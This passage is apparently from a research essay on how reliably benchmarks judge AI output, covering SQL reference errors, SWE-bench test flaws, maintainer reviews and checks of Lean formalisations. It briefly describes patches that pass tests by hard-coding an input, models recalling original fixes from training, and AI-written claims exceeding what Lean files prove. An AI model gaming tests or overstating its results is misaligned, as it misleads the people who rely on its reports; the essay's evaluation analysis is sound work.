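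Each question is worth one point, and after the corrections only three points separated seventh place from thirteenth. GSR's fall of nine places is especially sensitive to which corrections are made. When the team corrected only the reference queries by hand, GSR tied for third. CHESS came first with every set of corrections the team tried, so the evidence that the original leaderboard underrated it is stronger.

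Pei and colleagues report results consistent with this. They re-scored 19 systems on BIRD Mini-Dev with an LLM judge that first assesses each query against the question, then considers the reference as possible evidence that the query is wrong. GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution accuracy and 88.9% by the judge. SFT CodeS-15B, which had been trained for this kind of task, scored 50.8% and 49.0%. Pei and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model the habits of a dataset's annotators, which helps it match the references. The judge's verdicts matched those of experts on 91.8% of the 585 queries mentioned earlier, but none of those queries came from GPT-5, so its 88.9% score is less certain than the agreement rate suggests.

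### What the benchmark makers have corrected

Both benchmarks have changed since the versions that Jin and colleagues audited, so 52.8% and 62.8% are not the current error rates.

The BIRD team had announced in September 2023 that it had checked the whole Dev set and fixed every error it found, but many evidently remained. In November 2025 the team published another revision. Five PhD researchers led a review of every question, with help from engineers and master's students, and the team revised questions, notes and reference queries. In the release notes (BIRD, 2025), the team thanks Arcwise and other users for reporting problems, but does not say how many changes it made. It describes ambiguity as inherent to the task and promises a new setting in which models can ask the user for clarification.

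*BIRD Obfuscation* (2026), a dataset derived from BIRD, gives some idea of the scale. Its maker compared 10,164 BIRD questions with the corrected Dev set and a filtered version of the training set, and removed 2,739 (27%) as a result.

On the revised Dev set, GPT-5 scored 63.3% and the best model in the release notes, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%. If the LLM judge was roughly right about GPT-5, execution accuracy still marks many correct queries as wrong after the revision. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and Mini-Dev is only part of Dev.

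XLANG Lab first tried to fix Spider 2.0 by rewriting questions. In July 2025 it updated 71 of the 121 questions that Jin and colleagues later examined, which reduced the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8%. Some of the new wording introduced errors. One question asks for the percentage of motorcyclists killed in collisions, and the update added a formula that divides deaths by collisions. If several people die in one collision, the result can exceed 100%.

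The audit examined an earlier version of the reference queries, which the lab updated in October 2025. The lab has also repaired its scoring program and updated the affected scores. Some of the databases are live, which is another source of error. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* points out that a stored answer can become wrong when the data change, and recommends testing on fixed copies.

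By May 2026 the best system on Spider 2.0-Snow scored 90.3%. If the references were often wrong, a system could hardly score that high without reproducing their errors. The October corrections may have removed most of the faults that affect scores. But XLANG Lab has also published the reference answers so that developers can test their systems, and they may have adjusted their systems to match those answers. The leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributed.

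## Test suites and maintainers: program patches

A program has to work on many inputs, so researchers usually score it with a set of tests, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. In the best-known benchmarks of this kind, a model must repair real software by writing a *patch*, a set of changes to the existing code. Tests can accept an incorrect patch or reject a correct one, much as a faulty reference query can lead to either error when scoring SQL.

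### How hidden tests score a patch

SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task starts from an *issue*, a report of a bug or a request for a change, that the project's developers have since resolved. Their fix took the form of a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, which also contained new tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch must then pass two sets of them:

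- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software developers screened for fairness. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages and adds written requirements to each problem description.

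Suppose the company that sells lamps has a function that reads quantities from orders:

```python
def parse_quantity(text):
    return int(text)
```

A user reports that it crashes on "1,200" and asks for it to accept numbers with commas. The hidden tests are:

```python
def test_comma():   # fail-to-pass
    assert parse_quantity("1,200") == 1200

def test_plain():   # pass-to-pass
    assert parse_quantity("12") == 12
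```

A patch could pass both by returning 1200 whenever the text is exactly "1,200" and leaving everything else alone. A more natural mistake is to remove only the first comma, which works for "1,200" but crashes on "1,200,000".

Now suppose the developer who fixed the function also gave it a new error message, and added a test for that:

```python
def test_message():   # fail-to-pass
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="Not a quantity"):
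        parse_quantity("twelve")
```

The issue doesn't mention error messages. A patch that removes every comma and keeps Python's own message does everything the user asked for, and it fails:

| Patch | First two tests | All three tests | Resolves the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles only "1,200" | Pass | Fail | No |
| Removes the first comma | Pass | Fail | No |
| Removes every comma | Pass | Fail | Yes |
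| Removes the first comma, new message | Pass | Pass | No |

With all three tests, the suite rejects the correct patch and accepts a wrong one whose author happened to choose the right wording.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Some benchmark tests check for things the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an issue about a tool that draws diagrams of Python code and ignores type hints. The developers' fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails as soon as the test file loads. In another task, the developers resolved three issues with one pull request. The model sees only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three.

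OpenAI tried to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It had 93 developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, assigned three to each task, and excluded a task if any one of them reported a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

Many faults survived the screening. In an audit OpenAI published in February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the original implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. In total, about 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, plus any among those that o3 solved consistently. The 59.4%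 rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had chosen tasks that models tend to fail.

A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix. The tests for one task in Django, a framework for building websites, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the tasks or fixes in training. It stopped reporting Verified scores because of this exposure and the unfair tests.

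Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched the whole benchmark for overly strict tests. They gave two LLM judges the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both judges answered no. Among tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. It then flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (35%).

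One of the flagged tasks concerns a date selector in Django that crashes if somebody enters an enormous year. The issue is a request to stop the crash, but it doesn't specify what the function should return. The test accepts only the string "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as the selector already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

The 30 highest-scoring submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen their tests, allowing it to relax only requirements that the description left open. The loosened tests still had to reject the original code and accept the developers' fix. They then re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

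Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the test was fair. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches among the failures. Still, the difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests reject correct patches.

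Overly strict tests may be more common in tasks that nobody has screened. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training models. The audit counted a test as too strict only if it rejected an alternative fix that two AI systems judged valid, or that at least one of them judged valid after a debate. It found such tests in 1,091 tasks (48%).

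### Tests that accept wrong patches

Researchers write more tests to find false acceptances. The SWE-ABS project generated stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches and then tests that reject them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading systems.

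Stronger tests can be too strict as well, because they also derive from the developers' fix. The SWE-ABS team had inspected all 500 tasks and, in 53 of them, repaired tests that were too closely tied to that fix. Shen and colleagues then rechecked 90 Django patches that had passed the original tests, including 60 that had failed the stronger ones. They overturned eight of those failures. In seven cases the test checked an implementation detail, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test was broken. They also found three wrong patches among the 30 that had passed both sets of tests.

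That left 55 patches labelled wrong. For 32 of them, a Claude model judged that the issue might not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. These 32 patches still differ from the developers' fix in some way that matters to the program.

The two kinds of error may nearly cancel out in the total score, though the tests would still misjudge many individual patches. Aggarwal and Hu's figures imply that an average submission among the top 30 passes about 373 of the 500 tasks. If the stronger tests are right, about 74 of those passes are false acceptances. Discounting disputed requirements at the rate in the Django sample would reduce the 74 to roughly 30. In the other direction, counting every patch that passed the loosened tests would add 45 tasks to the median submission. These numbers are rough and come from different samples, so it is unclear whether SWE-bench Verified overstates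 or understates how many tasks leading systems solve.

### The audit and repair of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken.

An automated filter first used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and wrote reports, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before consulting the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%).

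OpenAI sorted the defects into four kinds. The examples here come from both benchmarks:

| Defect | Likely error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Rejects correct patches | The tests import `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Underspecified prompt | Rejects correct patches | The tests expect an app to be listed as "Sample", but the instructions don't say to remove ".app" |
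| Low-coverage tests | Accepts incomplete patches | The tests for a new cache cover only its error paths, so a cache that never stores anything passes |
| Misleading prompt | Rejects patches that follow the instructions | The instructions specify one type of input and the test supplies another |

The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review. OpenAI regards the agent review as conservative because the engineers more often saw several defects in one task. Both figures could be too low, because the initial filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Tasks with lenient tests produce few failures, so the filter may have missed some of them.

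Models can pass broken tasks. By July the best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 percentage points come from broken tasks. Models may have passed some with incomplete patches, and others by guessing an unstated detail or recalling the original fix.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI set out to repair the benchmark. They had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing possible defects that AI audits had flagged. If a test checked something that the instructions left out, the engineers added it to the instructions. They kept the change only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, followed the new instructions and wrote a program that passed the hidden tests. They discarded most tasks whose defects were in the tests themselves.

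In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. It classified 403 of these 480 tasks as having defects that can make correct patches fail, and 56 as having defects that make a task too easy or let incomplete patches pass. But for 247 of the 403, the problem was in the grading software or its environment, and many of those repairs only narrowed the set of tests that the software runs. The total of 480 is therefore a poor measure of how many patches the old version graded wrongly.

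The repairs turned many failures into passes. The team corrected the instructions for 27 tasks. Every earlier system had failed 18 of these, and all the leading systems now solve 15. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems passed 87.2%. These percentages still count patches that pass the tests, so they would include any false acceptances that the audits missed.

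### Asking the maintainers

Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, can also review patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) compared maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four active maintainers of three Python projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The published counts suggest that 265 patches passed the automated tests. The other 31 had failed and were included for a separate check.

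The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either approved each one or requested changes. They knew that some patches came from people and some from AI, but not which were which. They might have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code has a recognisable style and the human patches were already in the projects.

Those human patches provided a baseline. METR included 47 of the original fixes, all of which the projects had in fact accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, even for code that a project already uses. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by this baseline:

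adjusted approval rate = approval rate / 0.68

The adjusted rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers approved about 23% of all the AI patches, which the adjustment raises to 33%. Among patches that had passed the tests, maintainers approved about 39% of the AI ones and 68% of the human ones.

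The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted difference between about 16 and 29 points. The results also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that person's strictness may explain part of the pytest figure.

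Some of the rejected patches did what the issue asked. METR had the maintainers give a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality.** The patch does not resolve the issue, or it contains bugs.
- **Breaks other code.** The patch damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality.** The code is too long, for example, or doesn't follow the project's conventions.

The first two are semantic errors, so tests that passed such a patch falsely accepted it. A patch with poor style can still be semantically correct, so the tests' false acceptance rate is lower than the maintainers' rejection rate. METR published the breakdown as a chart without percentages. According to The Decoder's news article on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix also changed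 between models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed many more tests than its predecessor but also had more functional errors that the tests missed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models.

Matters of taste don't explain the whole difference. Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and gave about 85% of the human patches a score of 80% or more. When METR counted any AI patch scoring above 80% as a success, the results were much the same.

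METR gives several reasons not to treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and could not respond to the reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. Better prompts might have fixed many of the problems with style. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks a project runs on each proposed change, although they knew the patches had passed tests. However, METR asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

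The evidence on trends is weak. Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the models that were the best of their time were included. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed them 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's 61%, but METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and its maintainers could reject a working patch for poor style. Aggarwal and Hu also looked only at tasks with suspicious tests and at patches by the strongest systems. Once a system can solve most of the fair tasks, a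 larger share of its failures will come from the unfair ones.

### Later evidence on mergeable code

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's comparison using newer models. The closest later work is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells the AI coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and defined what they would require before accepting a patch. A patch that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality.

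When the benchmark came out in June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These results are already dated, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0. The scores also do not show how many of the low-scoring patches would have passed ordinary tests.

In one task, the model had to replace all of a program's warnings with calls to a new logging function. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The patch failed an essential requirement, because a later change to the logging function would affect only the first line of these warnings. No test of the program's current output would detect this, since the program still printed the same text.

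To reduce false rejections, FrontierCode sometimes uses an LLM to adapt a test to the names and wording in the patch before running it. This would let the correct `parse_quantity` patch pass, but an LLM that adapted the test too freely could also let a wrong patch pass. *SWE-Gate* (2026) uses separate tests for requirements that came up in code review, such as compatibility with older versions. It found that many patches passed the functional tests but failed these.

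Maintainers can also accept code that doesn't do what its author claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI agents had made to speed up software. Of the 30 accepted changes it measured, 9 brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. Many of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of the 28 cases examined, those tests also passed on the old code.

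## Human validation: how it is done and how reliable it is

METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes that their own projects had already accepted, so human verdicts vary too. Yet most of the error rates given so far for validators, reference answers and test suites come from people judging which outputs were right. Lean statements are useful for measuring how often such people are wrong, because a later proof or counterexample sometimes shows whether their judgement was correct.

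### Ways of checking an artefact by hand

The simplest method is for one expert to read the artefact beside the request. Take this Lean statement:

```lean
theorem mean_ineq (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by sorry
```

The brackets after the name introduce two real numbers and the assumptions that each is non-negative. The conclusion comes after the last colon on the first line. A reader who knows this can recognise the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means of two numbers.

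Suppose the model had left out the brackets around x + y. The conclusion would be √(xy) ≤ x + y/2, which is weaker but still true. It would compile and a prover could prove it, so a reader has to notice the missing brackets. If the model had instead left out the two assumptions, the statement would be false, since x = y = −1 gives 1 ≤ −1. Trying special values like this is a large part of the reader's work, and 0, 1 and the empty set are good ones to start with.

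Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, describe a game that taught their colleagues to check Lean versions of theorems for errors. An LLM gives the players two Lean versions of a theorem, one from Mathlib and one with a subtle planted error, and they have to find the error.

A second method is to ask several people and take a majority vote, as Zhang and colleagues did with the rejected outputs of their Lean agent. Their three reviewers did not see the LLM judges' grades, which could have influenced them.

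Often the person who knows what the artefact should mean can't read the language it is written in. A program can translate the artefact into plain language by fixed rules, and the author of the requirement then confirms or rejects the result. For the faulty traffic-light formula (G car) → F green, the rules might produce "If a car is waiting at every moment, then the light is green now or at some later time." An engineer who wanted every waiting car to get a green light would see the error without knowing temporal logic. An LLM would write a smoother sentence, but it might correct the error in its translation, and the engineer would then approve something that the formula doesn't express. Fixed rules avoid that problem, although the sentences become very hard to follow when the formula is long.

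Finally, an AI model can search for faults and leave the decision to people, as in the audit of SQL reference queries. This saves effort because the reviewers have a specific claim to check, but the model's report may sway them.

### How often reviewers agree

On 69 outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected, most of them from the agent, pairs of reviewers agreed between 69.6% and 74.6% of the time, as Zhang and colleagues report. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

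κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two reviewers always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two reviewers each reject 80% of the outputs at random. They will both reject 64% of the outputs and both accept 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 72%, kappa is (0.72 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.13. The actual reviewers' kappas were low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.27.

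The reviewers are probably more reliable than their results on this sample suggest. The sample contained only outputs that an LLM judge had rejected, and the human majority found 57 of the 69 unfaithful. Kappa tends to be low when nearly everything belongs to one class, and the faithful outputs in the sample were ones the judge had wrongly rejected. The same reviewers also scored 59 outputs that the AI system Aristotle had produced for randomly chosen statements, and on these, pairs of reviewers agreed between 75.9% and 91.1% of the time.

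Some disagreements were about what counts as faithful. One output is a statement that the map from x to (x, 1) is injective. It uses Mathlib's version of this map, whose type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. One reviewer accepted the output. The other two rejected it, evidently because the statement does not mention the homomorphism property. All three may have understood the mathematics, and a written rule for such cases would have led them to the same verdict.

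A majority vote corrects some of the individual reviewers' errors. If each of the three were wrong on 17% of the outputs, independently of the others, pairs would agree about 72% of the time, as they did, and the majority would be wrong on about 8%. But the reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, if none of them knows that Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, they will all miss the same mistake.

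The majority judged 12 of the 69 outputs faithful, but Lean later confirmed that two of those 12 contain errors. One omits the assumption that a ≤ b, without which the statement is false. The other requires a group to be isomorphic to a particular monoid, which is impossible for any group. In the review that Zhang and colleagues used for the systems without human labels, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found both errors.

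Those two models also did at least as well as an extra human reviewer would have. When two of the three human reviewers agreed on an output, the third matched them 77% to 84% of the time, depending on which person was left out, and the models matched them 84% to 91% of the time. There is less evidence about the outputs that both judges accepted. A single expert read a sample of these and confirmed 67 of 70, but we can't tell from one reader how far another expert would have agreed.

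### What careful experts missed

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, took much more care over each statement. They considered all 207 papers that this leading journal published between 2020 and mid-2026, apart from retractions and corrections, and rated how hard it would be to state each paper's main theorem in Lean. Over ten months they wrote 50 of the statements by hand. Mathematicians with experience of Lean then reviewed each one in depth, looking for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper. If the paper's meaning was unclear, the team asked its authors.

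Only after all this did the team run AI audits, first with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT-5.6 Sol, and then with Claude Fable 5 again. The models had the paper and the Lean file, with instructions to test special cases and look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof. People reviewed everything the models reported. The results for the 50 papers were:

| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
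| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| The paper itself lacked an assumption that the theorem needs | 7 |
| The team's Lean statement was wrong | 11 |

After experts had written and reviewed the 50 statements, 11 of them (22%) were still wrong. With so few statements, the true error rate for this kind of work could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. Browning and colleagues fixed all 11 before releasing the collection, called AnnalsChallenge, but do not describe the individual mistakes.

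They list ten slips in the published theorems, nearly all trivial. Manjul Bhargava's theorem on the Galois groups of random polynomials is false for polynomials of degree 2, so the Lean version requires a degree of at least 3. Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao's proof of Marton's conjecture needs a certain set to be nonempty. Another theorem bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is 0. These slips wouldn't mislead an expert, but a Lean statement that copied one literally would be false.

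According to the list, human review found two of the ten. One was a typing error, "least" for "greatest", and the other was an unstated convention that certain sets are measurable. Most of the other eight are edge cases like those above. Experts seem to overlook such cases because they never think of the theorem as applying to them, whereas a model told to test special values will try n = 0.

By 2 October 2026, users of LeanEval, a public leaderboard, had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements:

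| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Stated in Lean | Proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mathlib has all the definitions) | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | – |
| 5 (the definitions are a major research project) | 30 | 0 | – |

The proofs show that those 40 statements are true. A statement could still be too weak, but Browning and colleagues know of no further errors since the release. The third column also shows that the team mostly worked on theorems that were easy to state. The error rate could well be higher for theorems that are harder to state, since they need new definitions, and each definition can be wrong.

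Larger collections have the same trouble. The Formal Conjectures repository, which consists mainly of open problems, held 3,604 statements on the same date and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, which isn't an error rate because some statements may have needed several fixes and nobody knows how many errors remain. The formal statement of an open problem is especially hard to check because there is no known proof to test it with.

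### Buzzard's four questions

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026, far too many for anybody to check in this way. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI's models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Browning and colleagues produced and reviewed about five statements a month, and at that pace the 290 theorems with Lean code would take nearly five years. Reading existing statements is quicker than writing new ones, but checking them all would still be a lot of work.

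In November, Buzzard used the Xena Project blog to set out four questions that people should ask before they believe that Lean has checked a result, particularly if an AI model wrote the code:

| Question | How to answer it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | A person reads both | The code states a corollary instead of the theorem |
| Does the code compile? | Build the whole project | The file with the main theorem isn't part of the build |
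| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | List the axioms, or run comparator | A hidden `sorry` or an extra axiom |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Run independent kernels | The official kernel accepts an invalid proof |

The check in the second row is less simple than it looks. A project can build without errors because Lean never processed the file that matters, so the Lean community's guide recommends checking that the build includes it. Large proofs can also be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

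Programs can do most of the checking for the last three questions. The first needs a human reader, and the OpenAI release falls short most visibly there. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. Buzzard writes that nobody has yet answered all four questions for many of the papers, though he has no reason to expect the tests to fail.

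*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, applies the four questions to the site's own work, 26 Lean files written by the language model that also writes its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files in their current form. Two of the original files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems depended on an axiom that the site had said they didn't need. The most common fault, found in 13 statements on the site's pages, was claiming more than the files proved. AI agents compared the statements with the files, so this count isn't a human judgement, and the site has no particular standing in mathematics. But the example illustrates that successful kernel checks are little evidence that the English statements about a file are accurate.

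### How much there is to read

The best argument for trusting formal proofs is that a person can check a short statement and leave a very long proof to the machine. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that the system wrote them in 11 days, whereas the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, with about 500,000 lines, took around 20 person-years. No one will read 13 million lines, but the statement takes only a line or two and uses only natural numbers, powers and addition, so a mathematician can learn to read it in an afternoon. Liehr and colleagues make the same point from experience, and advise mathematicians who use LLMs to formalise their papers to learn to read Lean, which takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it.

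This works well when Mathlib already contains every definition that the statement uses, because many people have examined those definitions and built on them. When it doesn't, the statement is only as short as the new definitions behind it:

| Theorem | What a reader must check |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A line or two |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
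| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines |

The entry for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, covers only the statement, which has been proposed for the Formal Conjectures repository. The statement is so long because Mathlib lacks some of the objects it involves, such as the cycle class map.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI models wrote. The 5,600 lines in the table contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and thinks the strongest evidence that the statement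 is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

That argument is better than it may seem, but it only protects against missing groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would not accept a proof. But a definition that let in groups that don't belong would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so a person would still have to check that the list isn't too long.

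A reader can quickly spot a bad translation if its errors are glaring. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects comments from Lean users who opened the files and were much less impressed. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta's team had checked faithfulness mainly with other AI models.

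A few experts can't validate everything AI systems now produce. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics in Lean, but expect lasting damage if people rush it.

### Erdős problem 124: the right translation of the wrong version

Even a short statement in familiar terms can be the wrong one. On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had proved problem 124 from a website of Paul Erdős's open problems. The Lean community's forum had a thread about it, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Within an hour of the first message, Buzzard asked there for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement before people got too excited.

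Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied a few hours later. The proof was correct and solved a problem that Erdős had posed, but Erdős had posed two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper that he wrote with three colleagues. He left out a condition in two problem collections from 1997, and without it the problem is about as hard as a competition question. Aristotle had proved this easier version, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom thought that Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly in 1997.

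A reviewer who compared the Lean statement with either of the 1997 collections would have found a match and approved it. The reviewer would have noticed the difference only by also knowing the 1996 paper, or by being suspicious that a problem open for decades had a proof of a few lines. Bloom also pointed out that a problem can stay open for 30 years because hardly anybody has tried it, so a surprisingly easy proof doesn't necessarily mean the statement is wrong.

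### Navier–Stokes: a proved theorem and an unchecked argument

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can become infinite in a finite time ("blow up") when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. It published a paper and a Lean proof. The repository describes the Lean files as formalisations of the results in the papers. Many readers would take this to mean that Lean had checked the written argument.

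Bastounis and colleagues show that it had not. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they take no position on whether the written proof is right. Their complaint is that the two proofs are different, so the success of one is no guarantee of the other. The dispute is easier to follow with three questions kept apart:

| Question | Erdős 124 | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Has Lean accepted a proof of the Lean statement? | Yes | Yes |
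| Is that statement the intended theorem? | It matches the 1997 version, but not the original | Bastounis and colleagues accept that it is |
| Is the written argument the one that Lean checked? | People wrote an explanation of the proof afterwards | No, in at least two places |

A toy example from their paper shows how the third answer can be "no". The task is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user writes a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asks GPT-6 Astra to turn it into Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returns a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Lean accepts the model's proof, but the user's argument is still wrong.

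The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6. This lemma is about an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus, and it bounds the derivatives of the solution φ in terms of the derivatives of F. The written proof breaks F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has *r* bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a size of at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−r. Solving the equation can multiply it by about 1 + |k|, and taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies it by at most about (1 + |k|)^m. The total is therefore at most a constant times

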